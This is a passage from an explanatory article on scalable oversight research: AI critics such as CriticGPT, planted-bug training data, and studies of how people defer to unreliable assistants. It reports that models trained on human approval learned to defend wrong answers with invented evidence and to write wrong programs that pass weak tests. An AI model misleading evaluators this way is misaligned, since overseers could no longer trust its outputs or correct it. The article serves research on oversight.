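The misleading summaries offered a way to tell real flaws from ones that labelers were too easily persuaded to see, because the hidden flaw was known before the critic or any other labeler saw the summary. The labelers who wrote these summaries also wrote the critique that would expose the flaw, usually only one per summary. Afterward they checked whether the other labelers had found it and judged whether each of the other critiques was valid.

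For one question, a labeler summarized the duties of Azerbaijan's Ministry of Internal Affairs. The misleading version said that the ministry prevents crimes by judges, but the text gives it no authority over judges. The unassisted labeler complained about two omissions and missed the planted error. The assisted labeler saw a model critique that identified the error, and used that critique.

| Result on misleading summaries | Without help | With help |
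|---|---|---|
| Labeler found the planted flaw | 27% | 45% |
| Share of critiques that the summary's author considered valid | 73% | 71% |
| Valid critiques per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Critiques per summary that were both valid and novel | 0.18 | 0.24 |

Finding the planted flaw 45% of the time instead of 27% is an improvement of two-thirds, although the paper's introduction gives the improvement as 50%. Each percentage has a standard error of about 5 points. If the two groups are treated as independent, the gap is about two and a half times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The difference in novel critiques is smaller than its standard error and could easily be due to chance.

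This is the study's best evidence for the second claim of the original rationale, that people can train assistants that make their judgments more accurate. Labelers found more real flaws, and the share of valid critiques barely moved, so they were not accepting whatever the model wrote. But they also wrote more critiques in total, so the number of invalid ones rose from about 0.23 per summary without help to about 0.39 with it, as calculated from the table. Whether the extra valid critiques are worth the extra invalid ones depends on how much an invalid critique harms the label.

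The check offers less support for the fourth claim, about models that would otherwise learn to hide flaws. Even with help, labelers missed the planted flaw 55% of the time. The people who planted these flaws were also trying to fool only another reader, whereas a generator trained on assisted judgments would be rewarded for any flaw that got past both the reader and the critic.

### Larger models as critics of their own answers

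In these experiments the critic judged the work of an equally capable generator, and critics in real use would have to keep doing this as models improved. If critics improved more slowly than generators, each new model would be harder to supervise than the last.

To see which improved faster, Saunders and colleagues trained five models of increasing ability, had each one critique its own summaries, and asked labelers whether the critiques were helpful. The models differed in more than size, so the researchers ranked them by how well each predicted the labelers' examples after training.

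Larger models wrote summaries that were harder to fault. The share of summaries in which labelers found no flaw was under 15% for the weakest models and over 30% for the strongest. When the researchers paired critics and generators of different sizes, a given critic also did worse on summaries from larger generators. But as models grew, their critiques improved faster than their summaries became harder to criticize, so larger models more often wrote helpful critiques of their own summaries. This was true across all summaries and also when counting only those in which labelers had found a flaw themselves.

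Because labelers decide which summaries are flawed and which critiques are helpful, this measurement does not penalize the critic for missing a flaw that the labelers also miss. If larger models made more mistakes that both overlook, the result would look better than it should.

The team therefore also used four artificial tasks for which a program could check both the answers and the critiques:

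- adding two six-digit numbers
- finding values that make a logical formula true
- putting words in alphabetical order
- answering multiple-choice questions about a text

For example, a model might add 505,579 and 900,050 and get 1,505,629. The right critique is that the sixth digit from the right should be 4. On these tasks, larger models were generally better at critiquing their own wrong answers too, but the pattern was less consistent.

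Saunders and colleagues had no strong reason to believe that the improvement with scale was a fundamental trend. They did not know whether it would hold if they trained both the generator and the critic with reinforcement learning. Their models had learned only by imitation, which does not reward a generator for producing flaws that judges miss. The training set also contained more critiques of the larger models' answers, though the researchers thought this had little effect.

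### Useful critiques from a critic worse than people

Human critiques were still helpful substantially more often than the models' critiques. Labelers judged critiques from people and several models, all written about answers in which people had found flaws. The best model's critiques were helpful more often than those from models trained in the style of InstructGPT, OpenAI's earlier instruction-following model. The InstructGPT-style models had no training in critiquing summaries, and the researchers were surprised by how helpful their critiques were.

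A model can help labelers even if it is worse at critiquing than they are. It processes the whole text every time, and one of its eight critiques may be about a passage that the labeler skimmed. The labeler can ignore the other seven, although Saunders and colleagues note that too many invalid critiques would waste the labeler's time.

The critic seems to have been correcting careless mistakes. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), a short account of the study, stresses that summarization is not a difficult task for people, who need only about 10 minutes to evaluate a summary. The critic had learned from critiques by the same group of labelers that it later assisted, and Saunders and colleagues describe this as using the model to make the labelers more careful.

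Saunders and colleagues acknowledge that the errors in their labels may have been due to occasional carelessness. Such errors are mostly random, so collecting more labels would reduce them too. Critiques would be more valuable against systematic errors, which the experiment was not designed to measure. They also warn that good results on an easy task may not carry over to harder ones.

### Were critiques easier to judge than answers?

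The case for critiques assumes that people can check a critique more easily than they can judge a whole answer. In the study, labelers who ranked critiques by helpfulness agreed with one another about 75% of the time, no more often than when they ranked the answers themselves. This is a small piece of evidence against the assumption.

Ranking two critiques is harder than deciding whether one of them is true, because two correct complaints about a summary may differ only in how much they matter, which is a question of taste. Still, if critiques had turned a vague judgment into a simple factual check, labelers might have agreed more.

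Saunders and colleagues had no answer key for summaries, so they relied on labelers to judge what was true, even though labelers' mistakes were the reason for studying them. They recommended moving to harder tasks with more objective answers, such as programming, mathematics and riddles. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) later provided annotated errors for research on critiques and other kinds of scalable oversight.

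### The comparison test that came first

In RLHF, labelers usually choose the better of two answers, and Saunders and colleagues started with that task. They planned to treat the combined judgment of five unassisted people as ground truth and test whether critiques brought a single labeler closer to it.

Human-written critiques produced a statistically significant improvement, while the improvement from model-written critiques was small and could have been due to chance. Labelers made comparisons faster with help, though help did not make them faster at writing critiques. But the test needed far more labeling to show any effect, so the team dropped it and measured the number of flaws found instead, expecting a benefit to be easiest to see on that task.

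This weakens the link between the main result and better training. A labeler who finds an extra minor omission in each of two summaries may still prefer the same one as before. But the comparison test also had a weakness, because five unassisted people can all overlook the same flaw, and a labeler who noticed it with the critic's help would then seem wrong.

The team also did not train a generator on assisted judgments or train assistants to critique other critiques, leaving both to future work. They describe the experiment as a preliminary check for a two-step version of recursive reward modeling.

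### The limits of imitation

Saunders and colleagues also name a limitation of the training method. Because the critic learned by copying labelers, their knowledge roughly limited the flaws it could describe, and it was unlikely to write a critique that no labeler would have written. It could still point out a flaw that a particular person had missed.

That ceiling would matter little for summaries of short stories, which any careful reader can check, but a great deal for a security hole that no labeler knows about, since there would be no human critique of it to copy. If labelers could confirm such a hole once someone pointed it out, however, a critic could learn to find it by training on the labelers' judgments of its critiques.

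## Training a critic by reward: how CriticGPT worked

McAleese and colleagues trained CriticGPT with the usual steps of RLHF, except that contractors (the study's term for labelers) ranked critiques instead of answers. They also added a step before the ranking, in which a contractor put a bug into the code and so knew at least one thing that a good critique should mention.

Otherwise the team kept CriticGPT's training close to ChatGPT's, to see how much training specifically for critique would add. Both started from the same saved copy of a GPT-4 model, and CriticGPT's later training used less computation than ChatGPT's.

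### A critique of the file-opening program

CriticGPT receives a request and an answer and writes a list of comments, each under a quotation from the answer. In the CriticGPT study, "critique" means the whole list, whereas each of Saunders and colleagues' critiques described one flaw.

CriticGPT made three specific comments on Program A, which GPT-4 wrote for the "/safedir" task. One was the warning about the unsafe check, which also mentioned symbolic links (files that redirect to another location) and recommended a Python function that compares whole directory names. Another was that the program opens files only for reading, which might not suit people who need to write to them. The last was that printing the details of an error could expose sensitive information.

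The comment on the unsafe check is the valuable one. The request did not mention writing to files, and McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that the critic overstated how serious its other complaints were.

### Inserting a bug

GPT-4 made the "/safedir" mistake by itself, but much of the training data contained bugs that people had added on purpose. The requests and answers came from the data that OpenAI collects to train ChatGPT. The team selected answers in which at least half the lines were Python and kept only the largest block of code from each. A contractor then edited the code to introduce a subtle bug.

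In the study's example, a user wants a function that makes a list of n empty lists. ChatGPT's code, `[[] for _ in range(n)]`, creates n separate lists. The contractor changed it to `[[]] * n`, which looks equivalent but repeats a single list n times. If the program adds an item to one, the item appears in all of them. The contractor also described the bug in writing, as if they had found it while reviewing the code.

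The bugs had to be hard to catch, so the team asked contractors to run a critic on the edited code three times and confirm that it missed the bug at least once. If the attempts are independent, a bug that the critic catches 90% of the time passes this test 27% of the time, while a bug it catches half the time passes 88% of the time. The test therefore removes mostly easy bugs and keeps many that the critic sometimes catches. Those are useful for training because contractors can compare critiques that mention the bug with critiques that don't.

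The team did not enforce the rule strictly, but the rule made the bugs noticeably harder for both critics and the researchers to find. During several months of data collection, the team twice gave contractors a newer critic to test against. Much of the data therefore targeted ChatGPT's blind spots, and much targeted those of an early CriticGPT.

Saunders and colleagues had already tested their critic on planted flaws. Leike recommended the method in his 2023 talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* because it provides an answer key for realistic tasks that lack one. Introducing a flaw also takes less skill than finding one, so contractors can produce bugs that they might have missed in someone else's code.

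McAleese and colleagues report the size of their training data in tokens. Dividing their totals by their averages gives about 7,300 edited answers with three model-written critiques each, and about 5,700 unedited answers with four each. They say the large majority of their data came from edited code, but by this count only 56% of the answers were edited.

### Scoring the critiques

The team had contractors rate several qualities of each critique separately, each on a scale from 1 to 7, because a single rating would not show why one critique was more useful than another. For example, a critique that correctly describes a serious bug but also makes a false claim is probably more useful than one that makes only two minor complaints, both true.

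| Question about the critique | Meaning of 1 | Meaning of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Did it point out the known bug? | Definitely missed it | Definitely included it |
| Did it miss any clear and severe problems? | Missed some | Mentioned them all |
| Does it contain a nitpick? | No | Yes |
| Does it contain a fake problem? | No | Yes |
| How concise is it? | Very wordy | Very concise |
| How good is it compared with the others? | The worst | The best |

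A nitpick is a true but unimportant complaint. A fake problem, which the researchers also call a hallucinated bug, is a flaw the critique reports that does not exist. A critique is comprehensive if it includes every clear and severe problem, whether or not anyone knew about it beforehand.

Contractors saw four critiques of the same code side by side. When they had edited the code themselves, three critiques came from models and the fourth was their own description of the bug. They tended to rate their own descriptions higher than other people did, but they occasionally preferred a model's critique. In the tests of the finished critic, nobody rated a critique they had written. Contractors also explained their ratings in writing, and more experienced reviewers checked a random sample of their tasks (a median of 14% per contractor).

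The reward model learned to predict only the overall ranking, and the team used the separate ratings to measure results. The instructions told contractors to favor accurate, comprehensive and concise critiques that avoided nitpicks, but each contractor had to decide how to weigh a missed bug against a false claim. The reward model therefore learned an average of these decisions.

A 5 from one contractor may mean the same as a 6 from another, so the team looked at which critique scored higher within each comparison. It summarized the results as Elo ratings, a system best known from chess:

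P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R(B) − R(A)) / 400))

Here R(A) and R(B) are the ratings of the models or people who wrote the critiques. A lead of 100 points means raters prefer A's critiques 64% of the time, and a lead of 300 points means 85%. The formula has the same form as the one for reward models but uses a different scale.

### Why a known bug makes rankings more consistent

Without a known bug, ranking critiques can be as hard as judging the code. For example, a contractor might have to compare a claim that a rarely used library function will fail on certain inputs with a complaint about a misleading variable name. The contractor has to find out whether the claim is true, and whether the code has a worse problem that neither critique mentions. Someone short of time may choose the better-written critique. Many answers contain no severe flaw, and then the ranking depends on small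 matters of taste.

A contractor who knows that the code repeats a single list can start by checking whether each critique mentions that bug. Contractors agreed significantly more often on whether a critique mentioned the known bug than on whether it was comprehensive, contained a nitpick or hallucinated a problem.

Contractors often disagreed about which of two critiques was better overall, especially when the code was poorly rated ChatGPT output with no description of a known bug. They agreed significantly more often when the code contained an inserted bug and they could read its description.

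McAleese and colleagues also trained some critics only on rankings of critiques of unedited code. These critics did much worse on both natural and inserted bugs. The researchers suspect that disagreement among contractors produced a worse reward model. But the experiment does not isolate that cause, because unedited code also contains fewer serious bugs to train on. The result is also less certain than the main ones because GPT-4 did the rating instead of contractors.

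### What training did to the critic

Precision is the share of reported flaws that are real, and recall is the share of real flaws that a critique reports. A critic that comments only when it is almost certain has high precision but low recall, while one that questions every line has high recall but low precision.

On natural bugs, CriticGPT without search had much higher precision than ChatGPT but could be less comprehensive, because reward training had led it to leave out many types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs. Part of the gap in comprehensiveness arose because the production version of ChatGPT had been trained with more data and computation. When the team trained another version of ChatGPT with a setup closer to CriticGPT's, CriticGPT had higher precision and recall than that version.

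### Force Sampling Beam Search

To get longer critiques without retraining, the team added a procedure called Force Sampling Beam Search. It generates many candidate critiques of the same answer and uses the reward model to choose among them:

1. The program inserts the marker that opens a quotation, so the critic has to quote some part of the code and comment on it. The critic writes four versions.
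2. The reward model scores them, and the program keeps the best two.
3. The program removes the signal that ends each critique, along with any last paragraph that contains no quotation. It then opens a new quotation, which forces the critic to add a comment. The critic continues each of the two critiques in four ways, giving eight new candidates.
4. The program again keeps the best two and extends them, until it has completed four rounds.

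The first round produces four candidates and each of the other three produces eight, for a total of 28. With n versions per critique, k critiques kept and d rounds, the general formula is:

n × [k × (d − 1) + 1] = 4 × [2 × 3 + 1] = 28

The program then chooses from all 28 candidates, including the short ones from the first round. It picks the one with the highest final score:

final score = reward + length modifier × number of quotations

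The reward term is higher for critiques that contractors would probably like, and contractors had instructions to penalize nitpicks and false claims. The length term adds a fixed bonus for each additional quotation. An extra comment therefore raises a critique's final score only if it lowers the reward term by less than the bonus.

In an example with invented numbers, a program has three real flaws, and the search has produced a short, a medium and a long critique, each with one comment per quotation.

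| Critique | Comments | Real flaws found | Reward | Final score, modifier 0 | Final score, modifier 0.2 | Final score, modifier 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1 | 1 | 1.6 | **1.6** | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| Medium | 3 | 2 | 1.3 | 1.3 | **1.9** | 2.8 |
| Long | 6 | 3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.8 | **3.6** |

A modifier of 0 selects the short critique, which has 100% precision but only 33% recall. A modifier of 0.2 selects the medium critique, which has 67% precision and 67% recall. A modifier of 0.5 selects the long critique, which covers every flaw, but half of its comments are wrong.

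McAleese and colleagues tried four values of the modifier, which produced critiques averaging two, three, four and five quotations. The standard version of CriticGPT used the value that averaged four. Search alone did not account for CriticGPT's results, since ChatGPT combined with the same reward model and search procedure wrote more comprehensive critiques but never reached high precision.

### How many false alarms a real bug is worth

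Throughout the project, critiques that made more claims were more likely to catch a given bug, but also more likely to contain a nitpick or a hallucinated problem. Models that hallucinated more often also caught more bugs. The search lets developers choose a point on this tradeoff, but the researchers did not know which point would produce the best training data. Finding out would have required collecting a separate set of labels at each setting and training a generator on each set, which was too expensive.

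Trębacz and colleagues later wrote down what the choice depends on, for a code reviewer whose readers are software engineers. The expected value of showing a comment is:

P(correct) × C(saved) − C(verification) − P(incorrect) × C(false alarm)

C(saved) is the loss that a correct comment prevents, C(verification) is the effort of checking the comment, and C(false alarm) is the further harm from a wrong one. To use invented numbers, if catching a bug saves 60 minutes, checking a comment takes 5, and a false alarm wastes another 10, the comment is worth showing when its chance of being correct exceeds (5 + 10) / (60 + 10), or about 21%. If catching a minor flaw saves only 6 minutes, the chance has to exceed about 94%.

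OpenAI's engineers put precision first because people stop using a reviewer that wastes their time. For automatic checks that help train a code generator, they considered missing a mistake worse than raising a false alarm. A critic that helps contractors label training data falls somewhere between these cases. A contractor has to read every comment, but any bug that both the contractor and the critic miss can teach the generator something wrong.

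The tradeoff was still large in 2026. In *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research with enforced provenance* (2026), eight models reviewed versions of a scientific software toolkit. Each model caught between 31 and 46 of the 47 planted defects and rejected between 0 and 40 of the 69 versions without one. The three models that caught the most defects also wrongly rejected the most versions. The developers still chose the model with the highest catch rate, because a false rejection in their automated system only used up one of five allowed submissions and required another review.

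### Results for the critic alone

The human critiques used for comparison came from the same pool of experienced contractors that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT. The contractors could run the code and consult reference manuals. They could also decline tasks, but did so only 4% of the time, usually because a task was broken or not in English.

On code with inserted bugs, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to the contractors' more than 80% of the time. CriticGPT also caught many more of the bugs than the contractors did. So did ChatGPT, even though it had no special training for critique.

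On natural bugs, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human critiques 62.8% of the time and to ChatGPT critiques 62.7% of the time. The reported interval for the human comparison, 60.5% to 65.1%, is a 69% confidence interval. A standard 95% interval would run from about 58% to 67%, still clearly above 50%.

The contractors missed bugs mainly because they wrote shorter reviews, so much of the critic's advantage probably came from thoroughness. It matters in practice because companies hire reviewers like these, but it does not show that the critic understood the code better than a good programmer would.

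The team also compared training a model to write critiques with building a larger model. It trained models of several sizes, extended the trend for ChatGPT, and estimated that ChatGPT would need about 30 times as much pretraining compute to catch as many inserted bugs as CriticGPT did without search. The researchers call this a naive extrapolation. The comparison also favors CriticGPT, because its training consisted largely of finding bugs of this kind.

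### Inserted bugs and natural bugs

The fall from over 80% to 62.8% raises the question of how much the inserted bugs reveal about real mistakes, but the two test sets differ in more than the source of their bugs. The natural bugs came from ChatGPT answers that an earlier contractor had rated poorly, with a clear explanation of the problem. They were less severe and easier for people to find, so the human critiques had less room to fall behind.

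The case for critics depends most on natural bugs that people miss, but neither test set represents them. The inserted bugs were hard to find but artificial, and people had already found all the natural bugs in the other set.

An audience member at Leike's talk raised the related concern that an evaluator might detect the editing rather than the flaw. Leike agreed that the flaws should resemble natural ones and said it was an open question how much this would matter in practice. McAleese and colleagues found no obvious giveaway, since small models trained to recognize edited code struggled to do so.

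Earlier work on bug detection shows that a model can do well on artificial bugs but poorly on real ones. In *On Distribution Shift in Learning-based Bug Detectors*, He, Beurer-Kellner and Vechev (2022) trained a model to find places where code uses the wrong variable. It was nearly perfect on artificial bugs like those in its training data. When they replaced the test bugs with real ones from GitHub, precision fell by 7% and recall by 56%. When they also added a realistic amount of correct code, precision dropped to 3%.

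Much of that last drop comes from how rare bugs are. He et al. cite an estimate of about one buggy program for every 2,000 correct ones. At that rate, a detector that catches 90% of bugs and wrongly flags 1% of correct programs would raise about 20 false alarms for every 0.9 bugs it catches on average, a precision of about 4%. Those detectors were much simpler than GPT-4 and looked for only a few kinds of bug, so the numbers do not apply to CriticGPT. But both of CriticGPT's main test sets contained only code with known bugs, so they could not show how often it would report bugs in correct code.

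To get more natural bugs, McAleese and colleagues suggested training models to insert them. Later work on training models to repair code has tried this, with mixed results. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025), a model inserted bugs and then practiced fixing them, but when it was given simple instructions, its bugs became superficial one-line changes. *BugPilot* (2025) instead had models add new features to software and collected the bugs they introduced by accident. These accidental bugs were more natural and harder to fix than deliberate ones.

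In *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair*, Choi, Kaya and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model for inserting bugs into code. The reward was highest for bugs that the same model could fix in some, but not all, of four attempts. The bugs became harder over time but also less realistic, and the model's ability to fix human-made bugs improved at first and then declined. The researchers reduced the problem with 900 reference bugs, about half of which people had written or edited. They rewarded the model for making new bugs that resembled these and mixed the reference bugs into the repair training. Together, these changes raised the average share of bugs fixed by 7 percentage points over ordinary self-play. Models can thus insert most of the bugs themselves, but they seem to need realistic examples to imitate.

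### Short programs with bugs in one place

The edited answers in CriticGPT's training data averaged about 400 tokens, and 95% had no more than 660. The critic saw one block of code and could not open other files or explore a larger project. The critique format also suits bugs that the critic can quote, but some serious bugs come from several distant lines that are each reasonable alone. McAleese and colleagues did not investigate those. Difficulty mattered as well as length, since an early critic did not significantly help contractors judge solutions to hard competition problems.

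Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) tested reviewers on larger pieces of work in *CR-Bench-v2*. They traced real bugs in open-source Python projects back to the pull requests, or proposed sets of changes, that had introduced them, then had models review those pull requests. Because the projects had accepted these changes, the bugs are much closer to natural flaws that people miss, although people had written the code in most cases.

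On 174 such pull requests from 11 projects, the best systems detected only about a third of the known bugs, but nearly half of the most severe ones. Newer models had already overtaken GPT-5.2, the strongest model tested, so these figures understate what was possible by late 2026.

The results also show why precision alone can mislead. Gemini Code Assist, a commercial reviewer, found only 8.1% of the known bugs, even though 78.0% of its comments were useful. Self-critique can ease this tradeoff. All four models that Pereira and colleagues tried wrote a higher share of useful comments and found more of the bugs when they critiqued and revised their reviews before submitting them.

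### Hallucinated problems

CriticGPT hallucinated problems less often than ChatGPT but much more often than contractors working alone, and McAleese and colleagues describe its rate as still quite high. Contractors who worked with CriticGPT hallucinated problems less often than CriticGPT did by itself, but more often than contractors working alone. OpenAI added that contractors sometimes made labeling mistakes after reading a hallucinated problem.

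Such comments can be hard to recognize. CriticGPT warned that a short encryption program's library could be confused with an outdated and insecure one, and that the code did not check whether anyone had altered the message. A contractor who knows little about cryptography could easily accept both warnings, but the researchers report that at least one of the critic's comments on the program was a hallucination.

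The rate of false positives is also hard to measure. *When Does a Second Model Help* (2026), for example, counts every report that does not match a planted error as a false positive, even if it correctly describes an error that was already there. McAleese and colleagues avoided this by asking contractors whether a critique contained a fake problem. That method relies on contractors' ability to recognize fake problems, and they agreed less on this question than on whether a critique included the known bug.

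Newer models may make fewer such claims. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need* (2026) examined 27 cases in which Claude 5.5 models rejected a correct software fix. Only one rejection was based on a defect that does not occur, and two could not be verified. In the other 24, the models identified real defects, but in 18 cases the project's official fix had the same defect, and in five the defect was outside the problem the fix was meant to solve. The sample is small and covers rejections of a whole fix, not every comment in a review. Most objections to versions of the astrophysics pipeline without planted defects also concerned real weaknesses in the code or its tests. Readers still have to spend time checking a true but irrelevant complaint, but it is less likely than an invented bug to make a contractor mark correct code as wrong.

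## What human evaluators do with a critique

A critic may find more bugs than a contractor does, but it improves the training data only if the contractor accepts its correct comments and rejects its false ones. McAleese and colleagues tested this by having some contractors review code with CriticGPT's help while others worked alone.

### Editing a pre-filled critique

Contractors with help started from a form that the researchers had filled in with CriticGPT's critique. They could keep, reword or delete each comment and add their own. They often kept or deleted comments, but seldom reworded them or added new ones.

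That pattern explains much of the result, because a contractor who only deletes comments can remove false claims but cannot report a bug that the critic missed. The teams' critiques were much more comprehensive than those of contractors working alone, but no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's. They did contain fewer hallucinated problems and nitpicks than equally comprehensive critiques from CriticGPT, at any setting of its search procedure.

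On natural bugs, raters preferred the teams' critiques to unaided ones 60.4% of the time, with a 69% confidence interval of 58.0% to 62.8%. CriticGPT alone won 62.8% of the time against unaided critiques. Adding a person made the critiques more precise, but raters did not clearly like them more or less, because the two results are too close to separate.

It is unclear why contractors added so little. The critic may already have covered what they would have found, or they may have stopped searching because the form looked complete. Labelers in the 2022 summary study also wrote fewer critiques of their own when they had help. McAleese and colleagues did not try having contractors write their own critique before seeing the model's.

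### Second reviews of "flawless" answers

CriticGPT also reviewed ChatGPT training answers that a first contractor had rated "flawless". Most of these answers were not code, so they fell outside the tasks it had trained on. Whenever CriticGPT reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer again with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor found that the critique had identified a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. In a separate replication without critiques, second contractors gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers.

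The 6% refers to "flawless" answers in general, while the 24% refers only to those the critic had flagged, which were probably worse to begin with. The two figures therefore don't show that critiques made contractors four times as likely to notice a serious flaw.

Suppose 1,000 answers are rated "flawless" and an unaided second contractor would mark down 60 of them, or 6%. If the critic flags 250 answers, including all 60, unaided contractors would mark down 24% of the flagged answers. The whole gap could then come from which answers the critic flagged, even if reading the critiques changed nobody's mind. If the critic flagged nearly every answer, most of the gap would come from the critiques' influence on readers. McAleese and colleagues do not report what share of answers the critic flagged.

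A fair comparison would have two groups of contractors review the same flagged answers, with only one group seeing the critiques. Even then, a lower rating could mean that a contractor had confirmed a real flaw or believed a false one.

The result is still useful for a company that can recheck only some of its labels, which would find more bad ones by starting with the answers a critic flags. The team found that starting with the critiques the reward model scored highest could improve the selection further, because those critiques caught more problems and contained fewer hallucinations. Contractors also did not accept everything they read, since in 76% of cases they did not report a problem that substantially lowered the rating.

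### Choosing the correct program

Most of the study measured whether critiques named bugs, on the assumption that catching more bugs leads to better labels. An experiment in the appendix measured the accuracy of labels directly. The researchers took hard problems from programming competitions, where a set of tests shows whether a solution is right, and had ChatGPT attempt each problem repeatedly until they had one correct and one incorrect program. Contractors had 20 minutes to pick the correct one and could not run the code. Some saw one AI-written critique of each program.

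The critiques improved contractors' accuracy only slightly, and the gain could have been due to chance. There was plenty of room for improvement, because accuracy without critiques fell steeply as the problems got harder.

McAleese and colleagues suspect that the critic could not spot the bugs because it had less computation than they used to generate the programs. They had to generate many programs to find a correct solution to a problem hard enough to challenge the contractors, but gave the critic only one attempt at each program. They did not study the effect of giving the critic much more computation. The critic was also an early model that did not use the finished CriticGPT's search procedure.

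The ban on running code may have mattered too. Running one test confirms the flaw in the "/safedir" program, but a claim that a competition program fails on some unusual input is much harder to confirm by reading. Because the critic commented on both programs, a contractor might also have had to decide which of two plausible complaints was false.

This is weak evidence about critics in general, since a stronger critic might have succeeded. But it is the study's only test of whether critiques help people choose the better of two answers when the right choice is known, and RLHF uses people's choices between answers.

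### Deferring to an unreliable assistant

The results of Bowman and colleagues' 2022 trial had been more hopeful. People who could question an unreliable assistant did better than the assistant alone or people working without it. The participants credited tactics such as asking for specific facts and cross-examining the assistant about each possible answer.

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalyzed the data and found that participants were significantly less likely to answer the factual-knowledge questions correctly when the conversation went beyond one exchange. The same pattern appeared in a replication. Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants may have gained by answering the questions they knew and accepting the assistant's answer to the rest.

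Suppose a person knows the answers to 30% of a set of four-choice questions and guesses the rest, scoring 47.5%. The assistant is right 70% of the time, whether or not the person knows the answer. If the person keeps the answers they know and takes the assistant's answers for the rest, they score 30% + 0.7 × 70% = 79%. This simple strategy beats both the person and the assistant alone, without the person detecting any errors through questioning. The advantage over the assistant disappears once the assistant knows everything the person knows. This explanation does not fit the trial's other task, answering questions about a long text, where people and the assistant may have had different strengths.

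To remove this advantage, Recchia and colleagues chose questions that few participants could answer from memory. They recruited 192 people online and gave each four two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the invented language Lojban. Participants knew that the assistant, a version of GPT-3.5, was right most of the time. When asked directly, it had answered three of each person's four questions correctly. Participants first gave their own answer, then talked with the assistant and answered again. The researchers gave them Bowman and colleagues' tactics as advice.

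Talking with the assistant raised participants' accuracy from 55% to 71%, significantly below the 75% they would have scored by copying its direct answers. They moved less toward the assistant's answer when it was wrong, so they were not completely credulous. In 72 cases they reached the right answer although the assistant's direct answer had been wrong. In 20 of these, the assistant had switched to the right answer and argued for it. In another 40, the participant had drawn out contradictions, combined information from several questions, or both.

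Half of the participants also read an argument for each of the two answers before the conversation, and they deferred less to the assistant. On average, a participant who started out undecided would have moved to about 74% confidence in the assistant's answer after reading both arguments, rather than 83%. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. Those who had read both arguments did better when the assistant was wrong, but the researchers had not planned that comparison in advance.

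### Research that strengthens a wrong belief

People who only talk with an assistant have nothing independent to check its claims against, so in a second study, Recchia and colleagues let people search the web. They hired 106 freelancers, paid them $17.50 a question, and gave each 48 questions on similar topics over several weeks. Participants saw an answer and explanation from GPT-4, whose answers were right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question without using other AI systems. Half also received a list of points to check, written by GPT-4.

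The list did not help. People who had it answered 73% of the questions correctly, and people without it answered 74% correctly. Among the first 67 participants, those with the list did significantly worse. Experts judged that only about 40% of the suggested points would lead a non-expert in a useful direction.

One question shows why. Participants had to choose which of two Lojban sentences means "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry." The sentences differ in only one word, which GPT-4 translated as "cry" in one and "scream" in the other. Two of its suggestions were to look up those words, which would help settle the question. Another was to check the words for "At the funeral, I", which appear in both sentences. A participant who confirmed that translation could be more impressed with GPT-4's explanation but would be no closer to knowing which sentence was right.

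Across the study, participants were more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research, even when it was wrong. This was also true of the second group, who received an extra $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute the increase to confirmation bias, the tendency to favor information that supports what one already believes. They think participants may have grown more confident in the conclusion whenever they found support for any claim in the explanation.

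Some questions may have been hard enough that careful research misled people. Ten other people answered the questions using only web searches and scored 73%, so people were often wrong even without an AI answer to bias them. The group is small, but its score suggests that seeing a mostly correct AI answer added little to what people could find themselves. Two people in the group scored 90% and 88%, higher than anyone in the main study.

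### Answers that training has made more persuasive

GPT-4's explanations were not written to persuade these participants, but a generator trained with RLHF may learn to make wrong answers more convincing. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tested whether this happens without anyone intending it.

The researchers trained two models with about 7 billion parameters each. One chose between two answers to a question about a long text and argued for its choice, and the other solved programming problems. They trained the question-answering model once with a reward model built from general user preferences and once with a reward model built for the task. The programming model earned reward by passing the two simplest tests for each problem, which roughly matched how people checked the programs. Then 35 experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer,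 and 10 students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program. Neither group had AI help.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in human approval | Wrong outputs accepted before RLHF | Wrong outputs accepted after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

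Approval rose, but accuracy barely improved. The question-answering model learned to support wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more believable invented evidence. The wrong programs became harder to read and passed all the tests the students wrote for them. In one example, the program written after RLHF passed only 26.8% of the official tests, compared with 58.3% for the earlier version, but only the earlier version failed the student's first test. The students spent slightly more time on programs written after RLHF, so reduced effort did not cause their errors.

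These results have often been cited as evidence of the danger of training on human approval, but Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, found serious problems in the code. During training, the program cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the questions could no longer be answered from them. The generator could therefore rarely work out the right answer, and the reward models were not given the stories at all. This left the generator little to learn except how to sound convincing.

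Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, using a newer generator that reasoned before answering and giving both models the full story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, but had stayed around 50% in the original training. When they kept the new generator but withheld the stories again, accuracy stayed near chance, although it no longer fell as the reward rose. They did not repeat the tests with people or retrain the programming model. About a third of the programming problems had also been cut short, but the researchers would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the programming result.

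Wen's team replied in the LessWrong version of the critique that many training systems shorten texts. They had withheld the story from the task-specific reward model on purpose, to imitate people who have no time to check a long article. They stood by the claim that the models had learned to mislead unintentionally.

The objection undermines the question-answering results as evidence about ordinary RLHF. They still show what can happen when the source of the reward cannot check the answer, the situation scalable oversight is meant to prevent. The programming result is stronger evidence because the reward came from real tests that were merely too easy. A critic could help there by suggesting an input the students had not thought of. But nobody in the experiment had a critic, and Wen and colleagues note that most studies of AI help, unlike the 2022 summary study, have not tested it on subtle,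 misleading errors.

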